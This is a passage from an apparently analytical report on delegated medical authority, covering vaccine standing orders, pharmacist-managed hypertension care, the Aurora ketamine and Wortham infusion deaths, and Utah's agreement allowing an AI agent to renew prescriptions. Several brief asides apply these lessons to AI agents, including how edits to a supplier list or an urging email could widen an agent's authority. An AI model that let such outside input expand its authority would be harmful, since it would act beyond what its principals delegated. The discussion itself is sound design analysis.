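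The replacements have weaknesses too. Maryland's reference is fixed to a date, so it would still cover an older vaccine even if researchers later found a good reason to stop recommending it. Medical societies can be late, just as ACIP was. In June 2026 the SAVRR Council's *Interim Implementation Guidance* advised clinicians what to do if the autumn vaccines arrived before the societies published their recommendations, which the council expected in early September. Pharmacy organizations would prefer to rely less on outside documents. AACP's *Pharmacy Profession Unites to Publish Guiding Principles for State Policy*, from the association of pharmacy schools, urges legislators to let pharmacists prescribe vaccines on the basis of clinical evidence and their own expertise. That is a reasonable request for a licensed profession, but granting it would remove the written limit that makes a standing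 order easy to check.

### Scope that depends on someone else's document

In 2026 it became hard to tell which vaccine recommendations were in force. In January the government cut the number of diseases covered by routine childhood vaccination from 17 to 11. In March a federal judge paused that change, along with Kennedy's appointments to ACIP and every vote the new committee had taken (KFF, *The Court’s Opening Shot on Federal Vaccine Policy Changes*). In October a government lawyer told an appeals court that the committee could not meet because the courts might block any new members too (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*). Citing legal uncertainty, the CDC left its July 2025 COVID-19 recommendations in effect for the 2026–27 season (NCPA, 2026, *Guidelines on COVID-19 vaccines for this respiratory season*). A pharmacist whose authority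 depends on "current" ACIP recommendations might now need to follow the litigation to know what that authority covers.

When a delegator defines scope by reference to an outside document, whoever controls that document can change the scope. That can be worth doing, since a standing order that nobody updates will eventually authorize the wrong treatment. But the order should identify which version applies and give the delegate a rule for when the document is late, disputed or missing. The state laws that failed in 2025 had no rule for these cases, and governors and pharmacy boards had to supply one quickly.

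The same problem would arise if a company let an AI agent pay invoices from any supplier on a list that its purchasing department maintains. Anyone who could edit the list could extend the agent's authority, and an agent that checked it before every payment might act on a bad entry within seconds. A company worried about fraud would want removals from the list to bind the agent at once, and additions to wait until the person who delegated the authority has approved them. Maryland does the opposite, letting additions through and disregarding removals, because its legislators were chiefly worried about people losing access to vaccines.

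## Pharmacists who adjust blood pressure drugs under agreement with physicians

A pharmacist treating high blood pressure, or hypertension, under a collaborative practice agreement makes a series of decisions about the same patient, each depending on how the patient responded to the last. The condition can take months to control, and the first drug is often not enough. A nurse working under a vaccine order, by contrast, has usually finished with the patient after one injection.

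At each visit the pharmacist measures the patient's blood pressure and compares it with a target. If it is too high, the pharmacist can raise a dose, add a drug or switch to another. The pharmacist may also discover that the patient has stopped taking the pills. Some blood pressure drugs can affect the kidneys, so the pharmacist also orders blood tests and acts on the results. At any point the pharmacist may decide that the case needs a physician. The physician who signed the agreement does not approve any of these choices in advance.

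*Growth and Financial Outcomes of a Remote Physiologic Monitoring Service for Hypertension* describes an agreement with physicians that lets pharmacists at seven clinics in Columbus, Ohio, start, stop and adjust blood pressure drugs and order the laboratory tests needed to guide treatment. The clinics have nine clinical pharmacists and about 20,000 adult patients with hypertension. An estimated 60% of these patients, or about 12,000, have blood pressure above target. The pharmacists would be of limited help if a physician had to approve every dose change for those 12,000 people.

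Agreements differ in how closely they define the class of actions. In a sample from the Washington State Department of Health (2024), a flow chart directs the pharmacist to manage an adult's chronic disease that is "not at goal" under guidelines specific to that disease, so much of the scope depends on another document. The North Carolina Board of Pharmacy's *Clinical Pharmacist Practitioner Protocol Agreement* is narrower. A supervising physician must first evaluate the patient, the condition must be on a list, and the form specifies which classes of drug the pharmacist may use. According to a template from the American College of Clinical Pharmacy, some states require agreements to list every drug and dosage, while others require no list of drugs.

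### The Los Angeles barbershop trial

Victor, Lynch and colleagues (2018) tested collaborative practice agreements in Los Angeles County in *A Cluster-Randomized Trial of Blood-Pressure Reduction in Black Barbershops*. Black men in the United States die of high blood pressure at a higher rate than Black women or people of any other race, and they see physicians less often than Black women do. Many see their barber regularly, and the men in the trial had gone to the same shop about every two weeks for a decade.

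The researchers enrolled 319 Black men aged 35 to 79 at 52 Black-owned barbershops. Each man had a systolic pressure (the upper number in a reading) of at least 140 millimeters of mercury (mm Hg) on two screening days. The researchers excluded anyone receiving dialysis or chemotherapy. They randomly assigned whole shops, because men treated differently in the same shop might have influenced one another.

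In 28 shops, barbers encouraged customers to meet one of two pharmacists, who came to the shop and prescribed drugs under an agreement with each customer's doctor. In the other 24 shops, the control group, barbers encouraged customers to adopt healthier habits and make a doctor's appointment. Men in both groups received their screening results, follow-up calls and vouchers for haircuts.

Under the protocol, pharmacists were to start each man on two drugs at once. The preferred pair was amlodipine, which relaxes blood vessels, and a long-acting ACE inhibitor or angiotensin-receptor blocker, which counters a hormone that narrows the vessels. The preferred third drug was indapamide, a diuretic, which makes the kidneys remove more salt and water. If he needed a fourth, the pharmacist would add an aldosterone antagonist, which also acts on the body's salt balance. His insurance had to approve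 the starting pair, and pharmacists could substitute another class of drug for medical reasons.

Pharmacists measured each man's blood pressure about once a month. An automatic monitor took five readings at each visit and uploaded them directly, and the average of the last three was the result. After every medication change, the pharmacists tested the man's blood in the barbershop for electrolytes (salts such as potassium) and creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys work poorly. They sent his doctor a progress note after each meeting and regularly reviewed his treatment with physicians who specialized in hypertension.

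The table gives the results at six and twelve months. The twelve-month results come from *Sustainability of Blood Pressure Reduction in Black Barbershops* (Victor, Blyler and colleagues, 2019).

| Outcome | Pharmacist group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Average systolic pressure at the start | 152.8 mm Hg | 154.6 mm Hg |
| At six months | 125.8 mm Hg | 145.4 mm Hg |
| At twelve months | 123.8 mm Hg | 147.4 mm Hg |
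| Below 130/80 at six months | 63.6% | 11.7% |
| Below 130/80 at twelve months | 68.0% | 11.0% |
| Taking blood pressure drugs at twelve months | 100% | 65% |

After adjustment for initial differences between the groups, systolic pressure fell by 21.6 mm Hg more in the pharmacist group at six months (95% confidence interval 14.7 to 28.4) and by 20.8 mm Hg more at twelve. The benefit lasted even though the pharmacists reduced their visits from an average of seven in the first half of the year to four in the second. About 90% of the men stayed in the study for the full year.

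Neither group had a serious adverse event related to treatment. Three men in the pharmacist group developed acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, during the first six months. All three were taking indapamide and recovered after stopping it. No further cases occurred in the second six months. The researchers had no kidney data for the control group, so they could not determine whether pharmacist care caused more kidney injuries than ordinary care. The blood tests after each medication change probably helped the pharmacists catch these cases while they were still reversible.

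### Written limits and professional judgment

The trial specified who could enter, a blood pressure target below 130/80, the preferred order of the drugs, when to test the blood, and what the pharmacists had to report and to whom. A reviewer could check from the records whether most of these rules were followed without knowing much about medicine.

The pharmacists had to use their own judgment within those limits. They chose among the drugs in a class, decided whether a patient had a medical reason to depart from the preferred sequence, and weighed side effects against the benefit of lower blood pressure. They also had to decide when to involve a physician. The two papers describe no blood test result or blood pressure reading that automatically sent a patient back to a physician. The regular case reviews partly made up for this, because a specialist could notice a problem that the pharmacist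 had not escalated.

The protocol let pharmacists substitute drugs "when medically indicated," a condition loose enough that they could have used it to abandon the protocol, but they seldom departed from the starting drugs. After six months, 98.5% of their patients were taking an ACE inhibitor or an angiotensin-receptor blocker, and 94.7% were taking a drug from amlodipine's class. A delegator who allows an exception can still audit how often the delegate uses it. The same audit would be useful for an AI agent, since an agent that used an exception in half its cases would in effect be working under a different rule.

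The two pharmacists were also unusually well qualified. Both had doctorates in pharmacy and extra training and certification in hypertension, and they worked full time on a program with 139 men. The same agreement might work less well for a pharmacist with less training, less time or no specialist to consult.

### Separating the prescribing from the barbershop

The barbershop setting alone probably does not explain the result, because barbers in the control group also encouraged their customers to seek care. In an earlier trial by some of the same researchers, barbers checked blood pressure and urged men with high readings to see a doctor. Systolic pressure fell by only 2.5 mm Hg more than in shops that handed out pamphlets. Victor and colleagues attribute the small difference partly to the trial's design and partly to doctors, who rarely intensified the men's drug treatment.

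*Multilevel Interventions Demonstrate Mixed Effectiveness for Improving Blood Pressure Outcomes*, a rapid review, reports similar evidence from a subgroup analysis of a barber program. Blood pressure improved significantly among men whose barbers referred them to a hypertension specialist, but not among men referred to primary care physicians. This suggests that a referral helps only if the clinician changes the patient's treatment.

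The Los Angeles data fit this explanation. At six months, men in the two groups reported about the same number of recent doctor visits, but those in the pharmacist group took an average of 2.6 blood pressure drugs, compared with 1.4 in the control group. This is good evidence that the pharmacists used their authority to intensify treatment and that stronger treatment lowered blood pressure.

It is harder to say how much of the benefit came from delegating the prescribing, because the pharmacists also provided frequent, convenient care. In the first six months, the men averaged seven visits and four follow-up calls from a pharmacist, and contacted the pharmacist six times themselves. They also received $25 per visit toward drugs and travel. The pharmacists aimed for blood pressure below 130/80, while most community doctors at the time were probably aiming for below 140/90.

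Other differences may have inflated the result. Pharmacists took the final readings of their own patients, who had become used to the cuff, while interviewers took the control group's readings. The control group was also larger, possibly because it included more men who were reluctant to take prescription drugs and would have declined to enroll at a shop with a pharmacist.

The Los Angeles trial did not include a third group of shops where the same pharmacists visited just as often but had to ask a doctor to approve each change. Such a group could have isolated the effect of delegation. The trial's results support delegated prescribing as part of a closely supervised program, but they do not show how much worse the program would have done with per-action approval.

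### Larger trials and ordinary clinics

The average benefit of pharmacist care is much smaller than the barbershop result. Gastens, Tancredi and colleagues (2025), in *Pharmacists delivering hypertension care services*, reviewed 95 randomized trials with 31,168 participants. In the 76 trials with usable data on systolic pressure, pharmacist care lowered it by an average of 5.3 mm Hg more than usual care. That is still worthwhile, because a reduction of 5 mm Hg cuts the risk of major cardiovascular events by about 10%.

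The reviewers rated 54 trials as having a high risk of bias and none as having a low risk. They rated the certainty of the overall evidence as low, but as moderate when they excluded the high-risk trials. Without those trials, the average benefit was 4.8 mm Hg, so the weakest trials do not account for most of the effect.

The review does not show whether prescribing authority matters, because it groups pharmacists who changed prescriptions themselves with those who recommended changes to a physician. The average benefit was 6.1 mm Hg in trials in this combined group and 4.4 mm Hg in the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

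Results from Canada, where Victor and colleagues note that no agreement is required, suggest that pharmacists can achieve similar benefits without one. *Coordinated Primary-Care Access in Rural and Suburban Alberta* reports that in RxACTION, a trial of pharmacist prescribing in Alberta, systolic pressure fell by 6.6 mm Hg more with pharmacists than in the control group. *Pharmacist-integrated collaborative outpatient care for risk factor control across the cardiovascular-kidney-metabolic spectrum* combined three trials of collaborative care and found a difference of 7.1 mm Hg. The patients and programs differed, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that a signed agreement adds much to the treatment itself.

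The benefit of having pharmacists manage blood pressure drugs also depends on the quality of ordinary care. In *Comparing Pharmacist-Led Telehealth Care and Clinic-Based Care for Uncontrolled High Blood Pressure*, Margolis, Bergdall and colleagues (2022) studied 3,071 patients at 21 clinics in a health system serving Minnesota and western Wisconsin. Some clinics offered home blood pressure monitors and telephone care, usually from a pharmacist who managed the drugs. The others offered well-organized in-person care. After a year, average systolic pressure had fallen from 157 to 139 mm Hg in both groups.

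Both groups had the same treatment protocol, the same registry of patients with hypertension and the same standing order that let registered nurses adjust blood pressure drugs. The trial therefore compared two forms of care that both included delegation. An earlier trial with 450 volunteers compared similar pharmacist care with routine care and found a difference of 10 mm Hg in systolic pressure. Pharmacists may add less where a clinic already has a reliable way to notice high readings and adjust treatment.

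The larger trial was also a weak test of what pharmacists can do, because many patients did not receive care as planned. Only 27% of patients in the telehealth group had the planned follow-up within six weeks, compared with 32% in the clinic group. A clinician had to sign a referral before the pharmacist could begin, and clinicians in the telehealth group did so for 77% of eligible patients. Patients in the telehealth group rated their blood pressure care more highly than those in the clinic group and found it more convenient.

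A more recent program for Medicare patients had smaller effects. *Digital Pharmacist-Physician Collaborative Care Management of Hypertension for Medicare Patients* (2025) found that systolic pressure fell more with remote care led by pharmacists than in a comparison group, by an extra 1.7 mm Hg among Black patients and 3.2 mm Hg among White patients. Patients in the program were also more likely to take their drugs as prescribed, and they used hospitals and emergency departments less. Costs hardly changed.

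No one has yet shown that the full barbershop effect can be reproduced on a large scale. *Finding Optimal Locations for Implementing Innovative Hypertension Management Approaches* reported that the Los Angeles model had not been expanded to real-world settings. One obstacle is the time pharmacists spend traveling between shops. Victor and colleagues suggest using remote monitoring once a pharmacist has earned a patient's trust in person and brought his blood pressure under control.

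### When authority depends on the agreement

It is often hard to tell from a pharmacist's license what the pharmacist may do for a patient with heart disease. Lane and colleagues studied scope-of-practice laws and rated eight heart disease services as permitted, prohibited, conditional or unclear for each profession. In 10 of the 13 jurisdictions, all eight services, including prescribing blood pressure drugs, were conditional for pharmacists, who needed an agreement, supervision or further training. Two pharmacists with the same license can therefore have very different authority because their physicians signed different agreements.

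The other three jurisdictions differed sharply. Idaho probably allowed all eight services as part of a pharmacist's standard authority. The researchers could not tell whether Michigan allowed any of them, and they judged that North Carolina probably prohibited seven. That seems to conflict with the North Carolina pharmacy board's agreement form, probably because the form is for "clinical pharmacist practitioners", a separate designation, while the researchers were rating ordinary pharmacists.

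Some states limit how far away the collaborating physician may be, which makes it even harder to find one to sign in a remote town. The barbershop trial had the same problem in a large city, because 40% of the men had no doctor to sign for them. The researchers solved it by having one community physician supervise the care of most of these men.

Lane and colleagues would tie authority to accredited training instead, and Victor and colleagues favor either using agreements more widely or no longer requiring them. Ending the requirement would help patients whose pharmacist cannot find a physician willing to sign one. But the blood tests and specialist reviews that made the Los Angeles program safer were part of a written protocol, and a pharmacist's license does not guarantee either. A state that drops the agreement should still require monitoring for drugs that can injure the kidneys.

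## Two deaths under delegated medical authority

Paramedics also work from protocols that a physician has approved in advance. Unlike the pharmacists in Los Angeles, they may have only minutes to decide and no later visit to correct a dose. Colorado's ordinary rules barred paramedics from giving ketamine, a powerful sedative, outside a hospital, but an ambulance service's medical director, the physician who oversees it, could ask the state health department for a waiver. Westword cites a 2020 report that Colorado paramedics had given the drug 902 times in thirty months for a supposed condition called excited delirium.

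On August 24, 2019, paramedics in Aurora, Colorado, gave ketamine to Elijah McClain, a 23-year-old massage therapist who had been walking home. He died without recovering. The city council commissioned an independent review, *Investigation Report and Recommendations* (Smith, Costello and Villaseñor, 2021), which reconstructed the night from police body camera footage, documents and recorded interviews. The police and fire crew involved declined to speak to the reviewers, who made no finding on the cause of death or on anyone's legal responsibility.

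### Ketamine in Aurora

A caller had reported a man in a ski mask waving his arms, but said nobody was in danger. Police stopped McClain, who was unarmed, and took hold of him within ten seconds of leaving their car. In the struggle they twice applied a carotid hold, which presses on both sides of the neck to cut off blood to the brain. After they handcuffed him, he vomited and told them he could not breathe correctly. Officers were still holding him on the ground when the fire crew reached him at about 10:53 p.m.

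The paramedic Jeremy Cooper said he watched McClain for about a minute before deciding that McClain's behavior fit excited delirium. Peter Cichuniec, the senior paramedic, chose the dose. At about 10:59, Cooper injected 500 milligrams of ketamine into McClain's shoulder. Minutes later, in the ambulance, the crew found that McClain had no pulse. Hospital staff restored his circulation, but doctors declared him brain dead on August 27.

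Aurora's protocol allowed ketamine for an adult with "signs of excited delirium" if the safety of the patient or the crew was "of substantial concern". Excited delirium was supposed to be a syndrome of wild agitation and violent behavior. National education standards for ambulance crews still recognized it in 2019, although physicians disagreed about whether it was a legitimate diagnosis. According to The Colorado Sun (2021), Lesley Brooks, a physician who later helped review Colorado's waivers, objected that its criteria included aggression, increased strength and "police noncompliance", which she called subjective and inherently biased. The review noted that the diagnosis was associated with racial bias against African American men, such as McClain.

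These criteria cannot reliably distinguish a dangerous illness from a reaction to restraint. Smith and colleagues could not tell whether McClain was resisting the officers or trying to breathe, vomit or escape pain. Under the protocol, a paramedic could interpret any of these movements as a sign of excited delirium.

The crew could have looked for more objective evidence. Low blood sugar can cause similar agitation, and a finger-prick test can detect it. People with the supposed syndrome nearly always have a high temperature, which a paramedic can check roughly by touch. McClain's temperature was normal when he reached the hospital. The footage shows no hands-on examination before the injection.

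Cooper had also decided on ketamine about five minutes before he gave it, but he had to wait for the ambulance carrying the drug. McClain stopped speaking coherently during the wait. He appeared to thrash at times, but he did not move or make a sound for about the last minute before the injection. The footage does not show anyone checking whether he still needed a sedative.

### The weight estimate and the dose

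The protocol set the dose at 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Cichuniec estimated that McClain weighed 85 kilograms (about 190 pounds), which would call for 425 milligrams. McClain weighed 63.5 kilograms (140 pounds) at autopsy, so the protocol's dose for him was about 318 milligrams.

Cichuniec then rounded up. He told investigators that he had learned three doses in training: 300 milligrams for a small person, 400 for a medium one and 500 for a large one. The mistaken weight added about 107 milligrams to the dose and the rounding added another 75, making it 57% larger than the protocol allowed.

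He rounded up partly because the crew would have to call in for more if a smaller dose failed. Requiring a call before a second dose is a sensible form of escalation, but here it gave crews an incentive to make the first dose larger.

Smith and colleagues concluded that an informal practice had replaced the dosing rule on file with the state. They could not establish whether the medical director knew about it. They also found no conclusive evidence that a correct weight estimate would have saved McClain.

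### Police influence, monitoring and review

Officers told the crew that McClain was "definitely on something" and had "incredible strength". His blood later tested positive only for marijuana and ketamine. When Cooper said he would give ketamine, an officer replied, "Perfect, dude, perfect." Aurora's fire chief described a widespread sense in his department that "the patient is not a patient until the police say they are."

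Smith and colleagues saw a "concerning level of deference" to the police, but could not determine whether the paramedics felt pressure to act quickly. A sergeant told two junior members of the fire crew about the carotid hold, but both paramedics later said that nobody had told them what the officers had done to restrain McClain, apart from the handcuffs. The officers' opinion of what was wrong with him reached the paramedics more reliably than the fact that he had lost consciousness.

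The protocol also called for monitoring after the injection, including capnography, which measures the carbon dioxide a patient breathes out. The crew could not find the capnography monitor where they expected it and attached it only after McClain's heart had stopped. Earlier readings might have helped them anticipate his collapse and possibly prevent it. None of the three paramedics present delayed the injection until all the equipment was at his side.

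Four days after the injection, the fire department announced that its own review had found the crew's actions consistent with established protocols. In November 2019, its medical direction team did what the City of Aurora called a more thorough review. The team read the crew's and coroner's reports and spoke to the responders, then backed the diagnosis of excited delirium.

The crew wrote in their report that they had tried to check McClain's pulse, but Smith and colleagues found no such attempt in the footage. Smith and colleagues still praised the general design of the department's quality reviews. A well-designed audit can miss a failure if it relies heavily on the delegate's own account, especially when the auditors are also responsible for the protocol.

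### What Colorado changed

In July 2021, Governor Jared Polis signed a law that, according to VICE, essentially banned police from using ketamine or recommending it to sedate people, and severely limited when paramedics could use it. That same month, the state suspended excited delirium as a reason for giving the drug outside hospitals.

The health department had also appointed a panel of eight physicians and nurses to review its ketamine waivers. In December 2021 the panel reported that ketamine was safe if crews used it properly and monitored patients closely, according to Denver7. Anesthesiology News' *Use of Ketamine in Prehospital, Agitated Patients Focus of Review* (2022) lists two of the panel's main recommendations, that police should have no role in the decision to use ketamine and that excited delirium should not be an indication for it. HMP Global Learning Network's *Colorado Doctors'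 Group* reports that the panel also wanted statewide oversight and a dosing and monitoring checklist in every ambulance.

More surprisingly, the panel recommended standard doses for small, medium and large people, much like Aurora's informal practice. Standard doses spare a crew arithmetic in an emergency. If Cichuniec had classed McClain as small, he would have given him 300 milligrams, close to the correct dose. But the dose then depends on choosing the right category, so the state would need to set doses that are still safe when a paramedic chooses the wrong one.

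### The court cases

The original autopsy listed the cause of McClain's death as undetermined. The pathologist, Stephen Cina, later amended it to attribute the death to the ketamine injection, according to Sentinel Colorado. In September 2021, a grand jury indicted three police officers and both paramedics, as the Colorado Attorney General's Office (2021) announced. Aurora agreed that year to pay $15 million to settle a lawsuit by McClain's parents, PBS reports.

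In December 2023, a jury convicted both paramedics of criminally negligent homicide. It also convicted Cichuniec of second-degree assault for the unlawful administration of drugs, but acquitted Cooper of that charge. Cichuniec received a five-year prison sentence, which the judge reduced to four years of probation later in 2024, according to Good Morning America. Cooper's sentence included 14 months of work release.

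On June 4, 2026, the Colorado Court of Appeals reversed both homicide convictions and ordered new trials. The trial judge had told jurors to ask what a reasonable person would have done. When they asked for a definition of the standard of care, he told them to rely on the ordinary meanings of the words. As Colorado Lawyer's *People v. Cichuniec* (2026) explains, the appeals court held that jurors should have asked what a reasonable paramedic in Aurora in 2019 would have done when treating someone in McClain's condition.

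The court reversed the homicide conviction without acquitting Cichuniec. It found the evidence sufficient to convict him, but not overwhelming enough to rule out that the error affected the verdict. Cichuniec had admitted at trial that the dose was much higher than it should have been. The court upheld his assault conviction, finding enough evidence that he knew Cooper was acting for a purpose other than lawful medical treatment. Attorney General Phil Weiser told Courthouse News that he intended to ask the state Supreme Court to review the case.

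The new standard could matter a great deal at a retrial. Prosecutors argued that the paramedics violated their training and protocols, while the defense argued that they followed their training. Both sides could be partly right about the dose, because the training may have taught a shortcut that was not in the written protocol. The delegator should have noticed that difference long before the case went to court.

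### An infusion in Wortham, Texas

On July 10, 2023, Jenifer Cleveland, 47, went to Luxe MedSpa in Wortham, about 80 miles south of Dallas, for a spray tan and an intravenous infusion of vitamins and electrolytes. The spa's owner, Amber Johnson, who had opened it that April, gave the infusion. Johnson had no medical license and, according to the Texas Undergraduate Law Journal, no medical training.

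The spa's medical director was Michael Gallagher, an anesthesiologist based 106 miles away. He had agreed to the role but, according to the journal, had not implemented policies and procedures for the spa. No licensed medical staff were on site during the infusion, according to board documents described in *Texas anesthesiologist suspended following patient death* (Becker's ASC Review). Cleveland became unresponsive shortly after the infusion began, and died.

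The Freestone County Times, citing the medical board's account, reports that the infusion included TPN electrolytes, a prescription solution used in intravenous feeding. The solution contains potassium chloride, which can cause a fatal heart rhythm if it enters the blood too quickly.

On October 12, 2023, a disciplinary panel of the Texas Medical Board (2023) suspended Gallagher's license without first giving him notice. It found that he had failed to properly supervise an unlicensed person giving intravenous treatments, and that staff were not trained or prepared to manage the complications that led to a patient's death. According to O'Brien's *The Texas Med Spa IV Therapy Death* (2023), the board let him practice anesthesiology again in December but still barred him from supervising or delegating to anyone. This partial revocation was well targeted, because it removed the authority he had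 apparently misused and let him do other work.

The board and the autopsy differ on the cause of death. A 2024 board order, quoted by Law&Crime, states that Cleveland received the infusion "in an unsafe manner, leading to sudden cardiac arrest". Newswav's *Medspa owner accused of giving patient IV cocktail too quickly* reports that the autopsy found a sudden cardiac death of uncertain cause and could neither confirm nor rule out that the infusion had contributed. The board's official finding is therefore worded with more certainty than the medical evidence supports.

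The criminal allegations remain unproven. Johnson faces 14 charges and Gallagher 25, including felony murder for each, according to the Freestone County Times' *14 Counts Filed Against Owner, 25 Counts Against Medical Director Physician* (2026). Both pleaded not guilty. FOX 4's *Former Frisco doctor facing murder charge for 2023 medical spa death* reports that they appeared in court for their arraignment on July 30, 2026.

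Texas has since restricted who can order and give this kind of treatment. House Bill 3749, or Jenifer's Law, took effect on September 1, 2025, and covers elective intravenous therapy outside settings such as hospitals and physicians' offices. A physician may delegate the ordering of an infusion only to a physician assistant or an advanced practice registered nurse. Any of these two or a registered nurse may give the infusion. The physician must supervise adequately.

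The law clearly excludes someone with Johnson's qualifications. It constrains a director in Gallagher's position less, because "adequate" leaves room for argument about how much supervision a remote physician must provide.

### Five failures and the safeguards against them

Each failure in the table could occur without the others, and each needed a different safeguard.

| Failure | Case | How well established | Safeguard that had to work |
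|---|---|---|---|
| Vague trigger | Aurora | The wording is on record; the state later rejected the diagnosis as a reason for ketamine | Approval only of criteria that staff can observe or test |
| Wrong input | Aurora | The autopsy recorded the true weight | A second weight estimate and a dose that allows for error |
| Outside pressure | Aurora | Video shows deference to police, but its effect on the decision is uncertain | A medical assessment independent of the police |
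| Unqualified delegate | Wortham | Board finding; criminal charges unproven | A license check before the first patient |
| Absent delegator | Wortham | Board finding; criminal charges unproven | Regular supervision that an outsider can verify |

The medical director and the state were best placed to catch the vague trigger, because they had to approve ketamine's use before any paramedic could give it. Formal approval, which the federal hospital rule also requires, helps only if reviewers ask whether two trained people would apply the criteria to the same patient in the same way. Even with good criteria, the decision needs a second look just before the delegate acts. Smith and colleagues warn that following a chosen protocol from beginning to end can make a crew less likely to reconsider the diagnosis. They recommend a spoken check of the diagnosis, estimated weight, equipment and monitoring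 plan before sedation.

The Aurora crew performed one check before the injection, when Cooper confirmed with the ambulance paramedic that the dose was 500 milligrams and the drug had not expired. This could catch an error in filling the syringe, but not an error in the weight estimate used to set the dose. Catching that error would have required a second person to estimate the weight without hearing the first estimate.

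A lower dose per kilogram would also have given more protection. Smith and colleagues recommend moving toward 3 milligrams per kilogram, the bottom of the usual range. At that rate, even the mistaken estimate of 85 kilograms would have led to a dose of 255 milligrams, less than the old protocol allowed for McClain's true weight. When staff must estimate an input, whoever sets the limits on their authority should assume that some estimates will be badly wrong.

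Protecting paramedics from police pressure is harder because they also need information from the police. Officers could have told them about the carotid hold, the vomiting and how long McClain had been on the ground. In a structured handoff, which Smith and colleagues recommend, officers would pass on those facts and leave the diagnosis and the choice of drug to the medical crew. An AI agent needs a similar separation when it reads an email whose sender reports a problem and urges a particular action. It can use the facts as evidence, but the sender's request should not expand its authority.

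Gallagher, the spa's medical director, was the obvious person to check Johnson's qualifications, but that safeguard fails when the director is absent. Someone else needed to be able to verify Johnson's license and Gallagher's supervision. The Texas Undergraduate Law Journal points to the lack of a verification protocol in arrangements that let unlicensed owners operate under a physician's license.

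The licensing board was a poor substitute for that check because it did not act until three months after Cleveland died. It also has a heavy caseload. KCEN reports that the board received 8,927 complaints in 2020 and issued only 30 temporary suspensions. Monthly meetings like those Texas requires for delegated prescribing, with records sent to someone outside the spa, could have exposed the lack of supervision before July.

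In both cases, the people giving the drug were also unprepared for complications. The Aurora crew lacked a monitor at the patient's side, and the spa's staff did not know how to manage the complications that arose. A protocol can require that the equipment and a trained person be present before anyone starts. For an AI agent, the equivalent might be a rule against deleting any records until it has confirmed that a working backup exists.

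## Utah's agreement letting an AI system renew prescriptions

The spa in Wortham let an unlicensed person give a prescription drug, and nobody checked in time. Utah has knowingly let an unlicensed delegate, an AI agent built by the health technology company Doctronic, take part in prescribing under a written agreement with the state. The agent interviews patients online and, if a renewal seems appropriate, can send the prescription to their pharmacy. The Utah Department of Commerce, in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), called this the first state-approved program of its kind in the country.

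Despite its title, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is the version the parties signed on October 23 and 24, 2025. Utah's legislature created the Office in 2024, partly to let companies test AI products that existing rules would block. The Office cannot grant exceptions to those rules on its own, so the state's Division of Professional Licensing also signed.

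The agreement contains most of what a standing order needs: a formulary, a description of eligible patients, steps to follow, reasons to escalate and a plan for review. Doctronic wrote most of this itself in its proposed protocol, which is attached as a schedule. In the medical cases so far, the delegator or a public body usually wrote the protocol.

### The laws Utah agreed not to enforce

The Division promised not to enforce certain laws for 12 months, as long as Doctronic keeps to the agreement. Utah did not license the AI agent or rewrite its prescribing laws. The main promise covers unlawful conduct, such as practicing a profession without a license, and applies only to renewals made as the protocol describes. The state also relaxed its telehealth rules. For example, the AI agent meets the duty to document a patient's history if it follows the protocol's steps, and it does not have to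 give patients their medical records.

Each renewal names a physician as the prescriber, and the Division also promises not to discipline that physician merely for being named, provided the physician has no direct contact with the patient or another provider. Unlike the Texas rule on standing orders, Utah's promise makes no exception for a physician who had reason to doubt the delegate's competence, although it covers only discipline and not lawsuits.

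The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that every clinical agreement names licensed professionals who are responsible for what the AI does, and that the licensing standards that apply to them are "untouched". This is hard to reconcile with the promise in the Doctronic agreement.

The agreement therefore divides the delegator's usual work. Doctronic wrote the protocol, a physician supplies a name and license number, and two state agencies decide whether the program continues. A physician who signs a vaccine order can be asked to defend its criteria, but the physician named under this agreement has less reason to study them, at least once physicians no longer review each renewal.

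Other state law stays in force, including privacy law and a patient's right to sue. Doctronic's other services, such as its general health chatbot and $39 video visits with physicians, get no exemption. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA has signaled it does not plan to intervene. The program therefore also depends on the FDA not intervening.

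### What the agent may renew

The formulary has 192 entries, ranging from melatonin and vitamin E to antidepressants, birth control pills, non-insulin diabetes drugs and blood thinners. Each entry lists a drug name, one or two conditions and a broad class such as "Cardiovascular". Entries don't include doses because the original prescriber has already chosen the dose, and the agent may only repeat the existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days.

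The agent may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. It has much less authority than the pharmacists in the Los Angeles barbershops, who could add and switch drugs. Because it can only renew prescriptions, a clinician has already judged the drug suitable for the patient at least once.

The agreement is vaguer about how long that judgment remains valid. It limits the number of renewals for each drug according to "the accepted standard of care" and allows only "a limited number" before the patient must see a clinician, but it gives no number for any drug. A reviewer could not tell from the text whether a patient's fourth 90-day renewal was permitted.

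The formulary also groups together uses of a drug that should be handled differently. Its entry for prednisone, a steroid, lists only "Inflammation" and "Allergy", but some people take the drug for years and others take a short course that tapers off. Renewing a short course could be a mistake even if every detail on the label is correct.

### How a renewal works

A patient first proves their identity through an outside service that meets a federal standard for remote identity checks, then photographs the pill bottle or an old label. Doctronic's software matches the name to the patient and reads the drug and dose. It also checks Surescripts, a network that supplies prescription records, for a newer prescription. If it finds one with a different dose or schedule, the agent escalates the case to a Utah-licensed provider.

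If the software can't identify the patient or read the prescription, it offers only an email address for technical support. Stopping there keeps an unverified person from getting a drug, but it doesn't much help a real patient with a smudged label who is about to run out of blood pressure pills.

The agent then conducts an eight-part assessment:

- the exact drug, dose, frequency and route
- the condition it treats
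- whether it is working
- side effects
- interactions with the patient's other drugs and supplements
- recent changes in health, including whether the patient has had the appropriate laboratory tests
- allergies
- symptoms related to the drug or the condition

A careful physician would ask about the same things. But most of the answers come from the patient, and a patient who doesn't know their kidney function has declined cannot report it.

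The agreement does not specify which answers rule out a renewal, whereas the metformin protocol at the Washington refill center had a test that anyone could check. Doctronic's agent applies "evidence-based clinical guidelines" and escalates cases that exceed "predetermined safety thresholds", but the agreement identifies neither the guidelines nor the thresholds. Doctronic may well have precise rules in its software, but a pharmacist or member of the public who reads the agreement can't check a renewal against them.

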